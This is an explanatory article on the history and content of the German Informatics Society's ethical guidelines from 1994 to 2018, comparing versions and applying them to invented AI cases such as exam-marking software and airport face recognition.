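# The Ethical Guidelines of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik), 1994 to 2018

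## How the guidelines were written and adopted

The *Ethische Leitlinien* (ethical guidelines) are the professional code of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), Germany's society for informatics (computer science and its practical use). GI adopted them in 1994 and revised them in 2004 and 2018. The current 2018 text has a preamble and twelve short articles, ranging from professional competence to research and civil courage (standing up for human dignity at personal risk). GI wrote it for its members but also offers it as guidance to anyone who designs, builds, runs or uses an IT system.

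### GI and its members

GI was founded in 1969, the year German universities opened their first degree courses in informatics. It is the largest body representing the field in the German-speaking countries, according to *Gewissensbisse*, a book of ethical case studies (Class, Coy and colleagues, 2023). Under GI's bylaws (German Informatics Society, 2020), anyone who works in informatics, studies it or is interested in it can become an ordinary member, provided they are willing to support the society's aims. Companies and institutions can also join. GI had close ties to universities at first, but the number of members working in business and institutions has grown strongly since the 1980s, according to the society's short history of itself.

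A German doctor or lawyer needs a licence, and a professional chamber can punish breaches of the rules. Nobody needs a licence to write software, so a code for software professionals cannot control who enters the profession. Some societies still have power over their members. In *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?*, a speech that gives the fullest account of how the guidelines came about, Coy (2018) mentions that the British Computer Society could expel members and thereby, at least in the past, shut them out of certain public-sector jobs. He adds that GI cannot do that.

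GI therefore gave its code a different purpose. In the preamble to the first version (reprinted in *Informationsethik*, Capurro, Brellochs and Wiegerling 1995), GI aimed to make conflicts of professional ethics a matter for joint thought and action. It also declared an interest in supporting members who had put themselves in an exposed position by acting responsibly, and wanted to discuss ethical questions with the public. The drafters chose the word *Leitlinien* (guidelines) to stress how open these demands were.

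### The missile dispute and the founding of FIfF

According to Coy, the GI Presidium, the governing body that adopts the guidelines today, held in the early 1980s that ethical questions of informatics were not its responsibility. NATO had decided in 1979 to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe if arms talks with the Soviet Union failed. West Germany, where many of the missiles were to go, argued about the plan for years. Computer scientists had a particular stake in the debate because modern weapons depended on their work.

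In response, critics founded the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) in 1984, an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. Among the founders was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer pioneer who became one of the field's best-known critics. According to FIfF's own account, which Class and colleagues reprint, the founders wanted to break the silence of a profession that had played a large part in developing automated warfare, and they openly opposed the missiles. Nearly all FIfF members belonged to GI and stayed in it, and the two organisations have worked together repeatedly since.

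Coy is hardly a neutral witness to the quarrel. He sits on FIfF's advisory board and told the story while accepting FIfF's newly created Weizenbaum medal (editorial, FIfF-Kommunikation, 2018). He does not give the Presidium's reasons, and he concedes that nobody can now establish whether the refusal matched what GI's members wanted at the time.

### The working group of 1987

GI changed course fairly quickly and in 1987 set up a working group called "Informatik und Verantwortung" (informatics and responsibility), at the request of some members and with the Presidium's consent. Coy gives much of the credit to GI's division for informatics and society, and he regards the group's creation as a leap forward for an organisation that had so recently declared itself not responsible. He remarks that FIfF needed no such group because responsibility was part of its nature.

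Two years later the group published a paper under the same title, *Informatik und Verantwortung* (Rödiger, Coy et al. 1989), in GI's journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. The paper has fourteen authors and gives the group a longer name, which translates as "Limits of a responsible use of information technology". This name resembles the title of a 1985 article in the same journal, in which the computer scientist Christiane Floyd asked where the limits of responsible computer use lie. The journal's readers had therefore met the question before GI set up a committee to consider it.

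Coy traces the guidelines directly to this work. Their central idea is "collective ethics", which the drafters explained in notes to the first version. They took ethics to be about deliberate conduct in situations that custom and law have not yet shaped, where people have to think through the consequences for others, for their fellow creatures and for the environment. Individual ethics covers what one person can think through in this way, but one person cannot always foresee what an organisation, an economy or a culture will bring about. A programmer who writes one module of a personnel system may see nothing wrong with it, while the finished system lets an employer monitor its staff constantly. The drafters concluded that people who act together must also reflect together, especially when individual and collective ethics conflict.

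If no individual can foresee enough, a list of prohibitions addressed to individuals will not solve the problem. The drafters therefore focused on discussion across disciplines, help from a neutral third party in disputes, and a public collection of cases.

### Does informatics need an ethics of its own?

Not everyone accepted that there was an ethics of informatics to write down. In the year GI set up its working group, Wedekind (1987) raised the question of whether one existed in *Gibt es eine Ethik der Informatik?*, published in *Informatik-Spektrum*. Four years later, *Zehn Gebote für die Informatik?* (1991), "Ten Commandments for informatics?", discussed the difficulty of justifying an ethics for computer scientists.

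Busse (1999), in *Attribution von Verantwortung durch Metaphernanalyse*, a doctoral thesis from Tübingen, asks whether computers raise new ethical problems or whether their problems already belong to a general ethics of technology or science. Busse separates morality, a body of concrete norms, from ethics, the theory that examines and justifies such norms. By this definition, most of what is called computer ethics is not ethics, because it applies existing norms to problems that computers bring about. A hospital clerk who leaks patient records from a database breaks the same duty of confidentiality as one who leaks them from a filing cabinet. An ethics specific to computers would need questions that computers raise, or at least make pressing, and that have not already come up in another branch of ethics.

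This is a good objection to a special theory, but a much weaker one to the guidelines, because the drafters never tried to derive norms specific to informatics. In 1993 they held that the situation was new, and that even if the norms were old, nobody had yet worked out how they applied to it. In 2018 GI went further and took its values from the German constitution and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Coy insists that the guidelines were never meant to resemble the Ten Commandments.

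Busse sees the diffusion of responsibility as the core problem of computer ethics, which is close to the working group's own concern. If a system does exactly what its specification demands and the result is still wrong, the blame could fall on the user, the programmer, the systems analyst, the client, the software house or the organisation that runs the system. Large organisations of every kind have this problem, so it does not prove that informatics needs its own ethics. But it does give a society whose members hold nearly all of those positions a reason to agree on what they owe one another and the people affected.

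### The versions of 1994 and 2004

GI printed the first guidelines in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum* in 1993, a year before it adopted them. They consisted of fourteen articles, followed by explanatory notes that were longer than the articles. After adopting the guidelines in 1994, GI asked its members whether they were for or against them. Coy recalls that perhaps 20 were against and hundreds in favour, and adds that one cannot expect every member to answer such a question.

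The speaker was recalling these figures 24 years later and gave no turnout. If they are roughly right, there was no organised resistance to the guidelines. They cannot show that members in general had read the text, let alone felt bound by it.

Members of the working group later presented and wrote about the guidelines. Karl-Heinz Rödiger, who is listed first on the 1989 paper, presented them at GI's 1994 annual conference in *Informatik, Verantwortung und die Ethischen Leitlinien der GI* (Rödiger, 1994). *Zu den Ethischen Leitlinien der Gesellschaft für Informatik* (Rödiger and Wilhelm, 1996), an eight-page article about them, appeared in *Informatik-Spektrum*.

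In the last article of the first version, GI promised to revise the guidelines regularly. It revised them ten years later, in 2004. Coy calls this revision substantial but does not say who drafted it or who voted on it, and he mentions no ballot of the members like the one in 1994.

### The revision of 2018

By the time of the next revision, GI had a special interest group called "Informatik und Ethik" (the ethics group). From 2009, under the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, the group moved the emphasis from the rules to arguing about conflicts, mainly through short invented cases. In a leaflet, GI describes the group as a thorn in the side that wants to start controversial discussions, not as a supreme authority on ethics.

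Trinitis, Class and Ullrich (2019) report in their conference poster, *The German Informatics Society's new Ethical Guidelines*, that the main authors came largely from the ethics group, worked closely with GI's president and took up suggestions from numerous members. The president was Hannes Federrath, according to a September press release (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2018). Coy reports 150 contributions from a discussion held partly online. The drafters reviewed them and worked them into the text.

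The Presidium then spent a whole evening of its meeting working through the draft again, guided by Federrath and by Stefan Ullrich, a computer scientist and philosopher from the ethics group. Its members made small final changes and agreed on a joint resolution. This was a reversal for the Presidium, which had once declared that ethics was not its responsibility. Neither Coy nor the poster mentions a ballot of all members. Members could vote yes or no on a finished text in 1994, whereas in 2018 they could help to change the wording but the Presidium made the decision.

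The president of the Swiss informatics society took part in the ethics group while his own society was revising its 2006 guidelines. Don Gotterbarn of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large American society that published a new code in 2018, questioned GI's representative closely about the German plans.

Sources disagree on the exact date of adoption, but the one to cite is 29 June 2018, which appears on the official German text, Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Unsere Ethischen Leitlinien* (2018). The University of Oldenburg's *Ethical guidelines* (2019) gives the same date for the Presidium's decision, while Trinitis and colleagues, who include Ullrich himself, give 28 June. The likeliest explanation, though only a guess, is a two-day meeting, with the long evening on Thursday the 28th and the formal resolution on Friday.

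Coy's speech makes the date of approval slightly less certain. In the speech, which FIfF printed in its last issue of the year, he refers to the Presidium's final approval "this week". If he gave the speech in the autumn, he may have meant a later formality. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2018) was already presenting the text on slides in July, so it was ready by the summer.

### The Ethical Compass and the years since 2018

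GI has also issued a second version of the guidelines, the "Ethischer Kompass für Informatik-Fachleute" (Ethical Compass), which Class and colleagues print in full. It has the same twelve articles in almost the same words. The main difference is that the subject of its sentences is "informatics professionals" instead of "the GI member". With this version, GI addresses everyone who works in the field, including non-members, as well as all people who design, make, operate or use IT systems.

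The substitution makes the text easier to use in a company or classroom where few people belong to GI. In the guidelines, GI and its members commit themselves to keeping the rules, and GI can at least speak for a membership it consulted. But in the Compass, informatics professionals as a whole make that commitment, although most of them had no part in deciding to make it. For non-members, the sentence is better read as an invitation than as a promise they have already made.

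There is no sign that GI has adopted a new version since 2018, or publicly begun one. The guideline on good scientific practice that GI's board issued in June 2023 builds on the 2018 text's article on research (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2023). In November 2025, GI's English page still carried the 2018 version, in a translation that omits some sentences of the German (German Informatics Society, 2018). The ethics group could be circulating a draft privately.

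The bylaws that members of the German Informatics Society (GI) approved in December 2020 commit it to keeping the ethical guidelines "constantly updated in an ongoing discourse". They leave the adoption of guidelines and public statements to the Presidium, called the council in the English translation. The Presidium consists of the president, three vice-presidents, twelve directly elected members and the spokespersons of GI's various groups. Adoption requires the votes of more than half of all those entitled to vote, not just those present.

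## What the guidelines ask of members, and how that changed

In the 2018 text, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) states almost every duty in the present tense, for example that the GI member knows the relevant law, develops their judgement and fosters critical thinking. In both earlier versions, GI wrote that it "expected" such things of members. German statutes and bylaws often state duties in the present tense, so the change does not make the duties weaker. The choice of verb matters more, because an outsider can check whether a member "knows and observes" the law, while a member who "works towards" something may have done their duty even if nothing comes of it.

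### The three versions compared

The 1994 column below uses the text that Capurro and colleagues printed in 1993, so details of the adopted text may differ. One source for the 2004 version is a chapter by Debora Weber-Wulff, of the ethics group, in *Ethics of Computing Committees* (Berleur, Burmeister and colleagues, 2008), a handbook for national computing societies. Another is *Berufsethik, Computerethik und Wissenschaftsethik* (Nebel, 2017), a set of slides for an introductory programming course at Freiburg, which quotes thirteen of the 2004 version's fifteen articles almost word for word.

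| | 1994 (as printed in 1993) | 2004 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Addressees | Four parts: every member, leaders, teachers and researchers, GI itself | The same four parts | No parts; nearly all articles address every member |
| Articles in the parts on members / on GI | 8 / 6 | 9 / 6 | 11 / 1 (no parts) |
| Values invoked | Regard for different ways of life and their norms; "collective ethics" | "General moral demands"; individual and shared responsibility | German constitution and EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, above all human dignity |
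| Glossary | Nine entries | At least ten entries | None |

Over the years GI moved much of the burden from itself to its members, as the preambles show best. In 1993 the drafters wrote that a networked world made it necessary to think through possible actions and their effects across disciplines, and that this was mostly too much for individuals, so GI had to develop procedures for it. The 2018 preamble has nearly the same sentence about a networked world but ends with a call on every member. GI bound itself to the guidelines at the end of the first preamble, whereas in 2018 GI and its members commit themselves together.

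Members still don't have to think alone, because shared responsibility appears throughout the 2018 articles. But GI now asks every member to do something that the guidelines' first drafters thought one person could seldom manage.

### The preamble of 2018

GI's members feel bound above all to respect and protect human dignity, one of the values in the German constitution and the EU Charter. If a state, social or private norm contradicts these values, members must raise the matter, but this duty does not require them to refuse the work. For example, an employee of a public authority who believes that a planned database violates human dignity has to say so, even if a statute permits the database. GI uses the word "must" in the guidelines only for this duty and in the article on research.

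The preamble also contains two rights that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived from the constitution. The right to informational self-determination, from a 1983 ruling on the census, lets people decide in principle who may use their personal data and for what. The right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems comes from a 2008 ruling on secret searches of computers. Members promise to advance both through their actions. Constitutional rights chiefly bind the state, so GI asks its members to apply them in private companies as well. These rights give members a firmer basis for argument than the "general moral demands" of 2004, because courts have spent decades working out what they require.

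The guidelines also ask members to work towards organisations free of discrimination, and to consider people's differing needs and diversity when they design, make, run or use IT systems. The society's English translation makes the second part a description of the organisations instead of a duty of members. It also renders informational self-determination as "self-determination in information and communications technologies", which hides the link to personal data.

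The preamble ends by warning that there can be no final instructions or rigid rules for moral conduct. Checking a difficult case against each article is therefore not enough to settle it.

### Competence, law and judgement

Under Article 1, members acquire the current state of science and technology in their field, take it into account, criticise it constructively, and constantly improve their professional competence. In the handbook by Berleur and colleagues, Weber-Wulff concedes that keeping up to date is not a specifically moral demand, but considers it necessary for professional work. Nebel argues more convincingly that ethics does not compel anyone to be competent, but that it is irresponsible to knowingly put up with a lack of ability.

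"State of science and technology" sounds vague, but it has a precise legal background, which the drafters explained in the first glossary. They did not want to tie the guidelines to a fixed body of knowledge that would be out of date on the day of publication. So they borrowed a scale of three levels from the Federal Constitutional Court:

- Generally recognised rules of technology are those that most practitioners accept and have tested in practice. A published industrial standard is good evidence of such a rule.
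- The state of technology lies at the front of technical development, where general acceptance and long practical experience are not required.
- The state of science and technology demands whatever the latest scientific findings show to be necessary, even beyond what is technically feasible at present.

The drafters proposed the third level for a professional's own competence. For the systems that professionals build, they thought it was generally enough to meet what data protection law expects. For example, a developer who protects passwords with a method that most companies still use but researchers have broken could defend that choice under the first level, but not under the third. GI kept the phrase in 2018 but dropped the glossary, so readers today have to know the legal scale already or look it up in the older version.

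Article 2 adds that a member "constantly improves" their knowledge of the field in which people will use a system, and their ability to communicate. A member who writes software for a hospital ward has to understand how the ward works as well as how the software does. To judge a system's effects and propose suitable solutions, the member also needs to be willing to understand and consider the rights, needs and interests of the people affected. GI originally wrote "concerns and interests", changed this to "rights and interests" in 2004, and added "needs" in 2018.

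GI no longer defines who the affected people are. In 1993 the drafters took the term "affected" from data protection law, where it refers to the person the data are about, and extended it to every use of an informatics system. They included employees and users inside an organisation and citizens and customers outside it. The 1993 definition remains the best guide to what GI means, and nothing in the 2018 text conflicts with it.

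Article 3 has the firmest verbs in the guidelines. A member "knows and observes" the law on designing, making, running and using IT systems. The first glossary listed the main areas, including data protection, computer crime, copyright, product liability and telecommunications. Its drafters added that compliance with technical standards often, but by no means always, creates a presumption of legality. Members also help to shape the law within the limits of their expertise. This second duty was open-ended in 1993 and applied "where appropriate" in 2004.

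In Article 4, GI asks members to develop their judgement so that they can take part in design with individual and shared responsibility. They need to be willing to question their own conduct and that of their group in public debate, and to recognise the limits of their own judgement. The 2018 version added this last point and removed a sentence from 2004 that expected members to observe general moral demands and let them influence decisions. The removed sentence told members little about what to do. Recognising one's limits is a more practical demand because it gives members a reason to consult a lawyer, a nurse or a colleague before deciding. But it is hard to check from outside, because a person can develop their judgement for years and still judge badly.

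### Working conditions and organisation

GI used to make leaders responsible for working conditions. In 1993 it expected a leader to ensure conditions in which informatics professionals could critically check their tasks against the state of technology. The 2004 wording added training and the chance to evaluate results. Under Article 5 of the 2018 text, every member "works for" socially acceptable working conditions, with opportunities for further training and for shaping the work.

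The purpose changed along with the addressee, from securing the conditions for good work to focusing more on people's well-being. A tester who needed two more weeks to check a release could have pointed a manager directly to the 2004 article. Today the tester would have to argue from the duty of competence or from Article 6.

Article 6 uses a slightly stronger verb, "actively advocates". Members are to advocate organisational structures that promote and enable socially acceptable working conditions and the taking of individual and shared responsibility. The clause on responsibility is what remains of the working group's idea of collective ethics. In the earlier versions, leaders were also to provide for joint reflection in practice, through "communicative procedures" in 1993 and "opportunities for discussion" in 2004. GI left out both phrases in 2018.

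The German Informatics Society's English version of Article 6 ends after the working conditions and omits the clause on responsibility, so it almost repeats Article 5. It also narrows "working conditions" in both articles to "socially equitable contractual agreements concerning terms of employment". The German word *Arbeitsbedingung* can mean a contract term, but it can also mean a workload, an understaffed team or a deadline that leaves no time for testing. The opportunities for shaping one's work became "shared governance", which suggests a share in running the organisation. An English-speaking member could easily conclude that these articles are only about pay and contracts, when the German text is also about whether a team is able to take responsibility for what it builds.

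### Teaching and research

Under the 2018 guidelines, members who teach informatics should foster critical thinking, prepare learners for their individual and shared responsibility, and set an example themselves. Critical thinking is new in this version, and so is the duty in Article 7 for members learning informatics at school, at university or in further training to demand all this from their teachers. The German verb, *einfordern*, means to call for something one is entitled to. A student member whose degree course never covers responsibility therefore has a duty to complain.

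The English translation includes only the half of Article 7 that concerns teachers. This is a serious omission because GI admits students as ordinary members, and Article 7 is the only article in which it gives them a task of their own.

Kunau and Kienle (2022), in *Die ethischen Leitlinien der GI als Rahmen für Informatik und Gesellschaft*, present a bachelor's course at the Fachhochschule Dortmund, a university of applied sciences, that follows the guidelines and had by then run for seven semesters. It combines active forms of teaching with current topics meant to appeal to students emotionally as well. The course shows that a syllabus can be built on the guidelines, but it is much harder to find out whether graduates act differently at work.

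In 1993, the heading of the third part mentioned research, but GI did not add an article on it until 2004. Under today's Article 8, a member who does research "adheres to" the rules of good scientific practice, a verb as firm as the one the guidelines use for the law. GI also stresses openness about criticism and conflicts of interest, the ability to give and accept criticism, and a willingness to discuss the effects of one's work during the research.

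The article closes with two sentences saying that scientific research comes up against limits and that these must be made understandable. GI does not specify the limits. The natural reading is that researchers should explain what their methods and results cannot establish, for example that findings from a study of 200 students cannot be generalized to the whole population. The English version translates the first sentence as "Scientific research breaches boundaries", which is close to the opposite. A researcher who follows it might think the task was to announce which barriers the study had broken. Anyone judging a member's conduct under Articles 5 to 8 should work from the official German text.

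### Social consequences

In 2004, GI added an article on social responsibility to the part of the guidelines about itself, in which it supported using informatics systems to improve local and global living conditions. In 2018, it passed this task on to members. Under Article 10, a member "should contribute" to better living conditions by designing, making, running and using IT systems. Members should also use their influence on how a system is positioned, marketed and developed further, so that people use it in a way that is socially acceptable and, in another 2018 addition, sustainable.

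In German legal usage, *soll* (should) is weaker than *muss* (must) and allows justified exceptions. A member who maintains payroll software for a year without improving global living conditions has hardly broken Article 10. The duty over marketing likewise depends on having some influence over it, which a product manager usually has and a junior programmer often does not.

The sentence between these two mild ones is much stricter. Under it, the member "bears responsibility" for the social and societal effects of their work, with no "should" and no exception for effects that nobody could have foreseen. Taken literally, it demands more than anyone can do, and it is hard to reconcile with the first drafters' view that individuals often cannot foresee what an organisation will bring about. It makes more sense when read with the preamble, where GI asks members to discuss foreseeable effects and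 possible consequences. On this reading, members must look for likely harms beforehand and answer for them afterwards, but are not to blame for every use that a stranger later makes of the software.

### Participation and surveillance

The duty to involve affected people is the clearest case of one that became both wider and softer. In 1993 GI expected leaders to help give those affected an appropriate part in designing systems and their conditions of use. It also prohibited leaders from permitting any control techniques without the participation of those affected. The drafters took the meaning of "control technique" from Germany's Works Constitution Act, where it covered technical equipment objectively suited to monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. A works council, the elected body representing staff, has a right of co-determination over such equipment.

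GI tightened the rule in 2004. As Nebel quotes it, leaders were not to permit control or surveillance techniques without informing and involving the people affected. Hintze's *Ethik, Verhaltenscodices und der Fall Pfaff*, a set of seminar slides by a student based on GI's 2006 brochure, contains the same rule. In Weber-Wulff's English paraphrase, leaders "are not to participate in implementing instruments of control" without involving the people to be controlled. The German is stricter because it also covers a head of department who takes no part in a monitoring project but lets it go ahead.

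Article 11 of the 2018 text, headed "Enabling self-determination", has no such prohibition. Every member "works towards" appropriate participation by affected people in the design of IT systems and their conditions of use, especially for systems that could be used to influence, control or monitor those people.

A parcel company might want software that records how many parcels each worker scans per minute. Under the relevant article of the 2004 text, the head of IT could not let the software go live until the workers had been informed and involved, but the programmer who wrote it had no duty. Under the 2018 text, both must press for the workers to have a say. If management hears them out and refuses, the programmer and the head of IT have arguably done what Article 11 requires, even though the software still goes live.

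The new article applies to far more people. Programmers, testers and administrators often know about a monitoring function before any manager has thought about its effects, and GI now expects them to act on what they know. The article also covers more kinds of system. Nebel notes that the old rule was meant mainly for surveillance at work, while Article 11 protects customers, pupils and citizens as much as employees. The word "influence" extends the article to systems that steer people without watching them closely, such as a web shop designed to push customers into purchases.

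GI gave up a rule that anyone could check by finding out whether a company had told its staff about a system and involved them before switching it on. Whether a manager has worked hard enough towards "appropriate" participation is a matter of opinion, and the manager can nearly always point to some effort. GI also dropped the explicit duty to inform people.

The law makes up for part of this. Where a company has a works council, co-determination still applies, and a member who ignores it breaks Article 3. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect a month before GI adopted the 2018 text, generally requires organisations to tell people how they use their personal data. But many small companies have no works council, and works councils don't represent customers. Being told about a system also gives people much less say than helping to design it.

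GI probably had to use a softer verb once it addressed all members, since a junior programmer has no power to permit or forbid anything. Leaders do have that power, and can stop a system, so this was no reason to soften their duty. GI could have kept the old prohibition for them in a second sentence and asked all other members to work towards participation. Instead, the text gives the head of IT and the newest programmer the same duty.

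## Working through an ethical conflict, with AI as the example

GI offers no final instructions for moral conduct, so its ethics group recommends that a member with a real conflict talk the case through in a small group. Many of the invented cases the ethics group writes for practice concern artificial intelligence.

### How the method works

Coy explained in his 2018 speech that the participants outline the problem, describe the case openly, discuss it, sum up and then act. For practice, three or four people receive a one-page description of a conflict and have to decide what, if anything, needs doing.

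Participants have to accept that there are facts and argue without contradicting themselves. They also have to disclose their interests, an idea the group borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Coy wants people to at least answer truthfully when asked whose interests they represent. A consultant who earns a commission on a product can still argue for it, but can't hide the commission. The participants aim for a consensus that lets them act together.

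Coy contrasts this with mathematics, where a person can prove a theorem alone, without needing anyone who thinks differently. He considers this solitary way of thinking a major cause of faulty systems. Developers misunderstand the requirements, or the requirements made no sense to begin with, and in both cases people should have talked to each other beforehand.

The discussion usually goes wrong at the start, when everyone agrees that the case is clear. Someone then asks one participant to explain it, another disputes the facts, and the rest join in. Coy once spent three quarters of an hour discussing a "clear" case with GI's president, and by the end they had only worked out what it was about. He still considers the time well spent. If they had voted after five minutes, they might well have been voting on different cases without noticing. It therefore helps to have one person describe the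 case aloud before anyone proposes a solution.

Coy concedes that the method only works with people who are willing to talk. He doesn't discuss differences in power, although a junior developer who is willing to talk may still not dare to contradict a manager in the same group. Affected people are also absent unless somebody invites them, so four colleagues can reach a consensus on monitoring software without hearing from anyone their employer will monitor with it.

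### The book and the column

In 2009, members of the ethics group published a first book of cases, *Gewissensbisse* ("pangs of conscience"), on biometrics, data protection and intellectual property. That August they started a column in *Informatik-Spektrum* with the punning title *Gewissensbits*. The column moved to GI's magazine *.inf* in 2023, and its latest case dates from July 2026, according to GI's list.

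The 2023 book, also called *Gewissensbisse*, contains 50 cases, each of which ends with questions and has no solution. Class and colleagues argue that there is no algorithm for finding the right answer, because people arrive at ethical insights only through discussion. The editors still say that some conduct is immoral, and they start from the principle that human dignity is inviolable.

The index lists 17 of the 50 cases under the heading "AI and automated decisions". One is about a self-driving car, and another is about engineers whose employer wants to connect their image recognition software directly to the trigger of a weapon. The oldest of the 17 is "SuperGrade", from 2011.

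### Experience in schools and universities

For a school lesson, Class and colleagues recommend at least 90 minutes. The teacher introduces the subject in no more than 15 minutes, for example with the Ethical Compass, and divides the pupils into groups of three to five. The pupils read their case alone for 15 to 20 minutes, then discuss it for about half an hour while making a poster with a possible solution, which they present in five minutes. The poster is meant to start a discussion, and it also keeps a group from ending with a list of open questions.

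The editors have tried this mainly with older pupils and report good experiences. They repeatedly saw nearly every pupil expect the case to have a simple solution, then find that others in the group had a quite different one in mind. Much the same thing happened to Coy and GI's president.

At the Technical University of Munich, the cases are part of a seminar in which each student gives a 45-minute talk and then presents two or three theses for another 45 minutes of discussion. The seminar has twelve places and has attracted up to 350 applicants, which suggests a great deal of interest even if some applied for other reasons. Applicant numbers don't measure what the students learned, though. The editors are describing lessons with their own material, and they don't compare their students with others who were taught differently.

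### A worked case: SuperGrade

Christina Class and Debora Weber-Wulff wrote this case about SuperGrade, a company whose software marks exams. It is the only product on the market that can also mark answers in a student's own words. The software compares each answer with the examiner's model answers, using neural networks, statistical analysis and several measures of how much two texts differ. The marks are reliable only if the model answers cover a wide range of correct replies and the students use the technical terms taught in the course. Students may lose marks for poor spelling or for explaining a concept correctly without naming it.

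The fictional University of Fresenhagen has bought the software because the ministry wants universities to give applicants credit for what they learned before their studies. Applicants who pass the exam for a basic course will receive the credits for it. Martina Mayer, from the university's computing centre, and Hans Heller, a professor, try out the software on the introductory informatics course. With some effort, Mayer words two correct answers so awkwardly that the software rejects them. Programming questions are a particular problem because they can have so many correct solutions.

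Heller is delighted with the software. He finds marking a nuisance, would rather have his assistants do research, and wants to use the software in his regular teaching too. Mayer doubts that it will treat everyone fairly. But the university has already held a press conference, and the first exams are next week.

Mayer has to settle whether these applicants should sit this exam next week, with the software alone determining who passes. A group might begin by asking whether machines should mark exams at all, but she doesn't have to settle that.

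Describing the case openly soon reveals missing details. Class and Weber-Wulff don't mention whether anyone checks the failed papers, whether applicants can appeal, or what happens to those who fail. If they can take the course like everyone else, a wrong mark means an extra semester's work in one subject. If they need the credits to be admitted, they could lose their place.

It is also unclear what Mayer's two rejected answers show. She had to try hard to find them, which counts in the software's favour. But she had helped to enter the model answers, so she knew their wording. An applicant who learned programming at work may never have come across the terms used in the course, so the software is most likely to fail the people the university bought it for.

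Heller would save time, the university's management has made a public promise, and Mayer's job is to get the software running. The applicants want their credits, but nobody in the room represents them. Heller's interest in saving time doesn't make him wrong, and his assistants make mistakes too. But their mistakes will vary from one assistant to another, while the software is likely to make the same mistake with everyone who words an answer in a certain way.

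### Applying Articles 2, 4, 10 and 11

Article 2 is the most useful here. It requires Mayer and Heller to understand how people will use the software and to be willing to consider the applicants' rights, needs and interests. To do this, they could give the exam questions to a dozen people who learned programming outside university and see how they word their answers. But GI doesn't say how many wrong marks are too many, or how to weigh an applicant who fails unfairly against one who would have no exam to sit if the university gave up the software.

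Under Article 4, both have to question their own conduct and recognise the limits of their judgement. Heller could ask himself whether he would trust the software so readily if he enjoyed marking. Neither can work out an error rate from two answers. To find one, they could have the software and two examiners separately mark a few hundred old exam answers, then compare the results. This is ordinary good practice, but GI doesn't ask for it in Article 4. GI also leaves open who decides if Mayer still has doubts after the discussion and Heller has none.

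Article 10 supports both sides. Members should contribute to better living conditions, and giving people credit for what they learned at work does that. They also bear responsibility for the social effects of what they do, and an unfair mark can affect someone's career. Any GI members at the company should use their influence on its marketing, for instance by making sure universities know about the problem with technical terms. If an applicant fails unfairly, the company can blame the model answers, Heller can blame the software, and the management can say it relied on both. GI doesn't say how they should share the responsibility.

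Under Article 11, Mayer and Heller have to work towards appropriate participation by the applicants. They can't ask people who have yet to apply, but student representatives and recent applicants could comment on the rules of the exam. GI considers participation especially important where control is involved. Whether marking exams counts as control is debatable, but an exam measures performance at least as directly as workplace monitoring software does. Either way, GI gives applicants no right to an explanation of their mark or to have a person re-mark their exam.

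One defensible decision would be to hold the exam as planned but have an examiner also mark every paper, and count only the examiner's mark. The university would tell applicants in advance that the software looks for technical terms, and Heller would wait for the results before using it in his own teaching. His assistants would lose the time he wanted to save, but the university would learn the software's actual error rate. Checking only the failed papers would take less work, but would miss applicants who passed when they shouldn't have. Another group might reasonably prefer to postpone the exam.

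A group discussing the case today should also check the law, as Article 3 requires, because it has changed a great deal since 2011. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may make significant, fully automated decisions about people only in certain cases, and usually have to offer human review. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and sets requirements for their accuracy and for human oversight.

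### How far the guidelines reach AI

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) mentions neither AI nor automated decisions in its 2018 guidelines, but it refers throughout to "IT systems", which include AI. Software that marks exams, for example, is an IT system whether it uses a neural network or a list of keywords. GI has also called the guidelines a relevant standard for developing and using social media, which it doesn't name in them either.

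The ethics group treats AI as part of its subject. Of the 14 cases published in *.inf*, three mention AI in the title: one about a pastoral conversation with an AI, one about developing software with an AI "colleague", and one about AI that checks AI. In the English version of the software case, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2024) asks whether a company that gives away an AI programming tool has done enough by displaying a warning about misuse. It also asks whether ethical principles can be built into AI at all, and what a code of ethics might look like. These are questions for discussion, but they suggest that the group doesn't regard the 2018 text as its final position on AI.

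The general wording has kept the guidelines usable while the technology changed, but it also means that GI sets no rule on testing a system or explaining its results. A member can try to derive a duty to test from Article 1 by arguing that testing on realistic data is part of the state of science and technology, so skipping it ignores that state. The argument is sound, but a manager under time pressure can dispute it more easily than an explicit rule.

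Another case in the 2023 book, "Statistische Irrungen" (statistical errors), shows why such a rule would be useful. A company develops face recognition to help the police find wanted people at airports. In a two-month trial, actors playing wanted people pass through security 1,500 times, and the system misses them 8 times. It also wrongly flags 183 of 163,847 passengers, or 0.11%. The company announces this error rate to the press, and the police decide to use the system at a large airport.

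The figure is correct but misleading. In the trial, 1,492 of the 1,675 alarms were right, about 89%, because the company had sent so many "wanted" people through. Suppose 30,000 ordinary passengers and one wanted person pass through the large airport in a day. At the same error rate, the system would flag about 33 innocent people and, almost certainly, the wanted one, so about 97% of the alarms would be false. In the story, one of the developers is stopped by mistake and misses his flight.

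A GI member at the company could object to the announcement under the marketing clause of Article 10. But GI has no rule specifying which figures a developer must publish or requiring a trial to resemble real use.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) went further in the code it adopted the same month, June 2018. Under principle 2.5, members should take extraordinary care to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. The ACM doesn't say how many errors are acceptable either, but Mayer could cite this principle directly to her management, whereas with GI's guidelines she has to build an argument from several articles.

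### Do such guidelines change anything?

More detailed wording may not help much if nobody has to follow it. Thiel (2020) searched for ethical guidelines on algorithms on behalf of the organisation AlgorithmWatch and reports the results in *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much Ado About Little"). By October 2019 she had found 109 sets of guidelines from 95 companies, associations, governments and other bodies. She judged that 32 of them ought to have some way of ensuring compliance. Only three clearly did, and another four did in part. The figures were preliminary.

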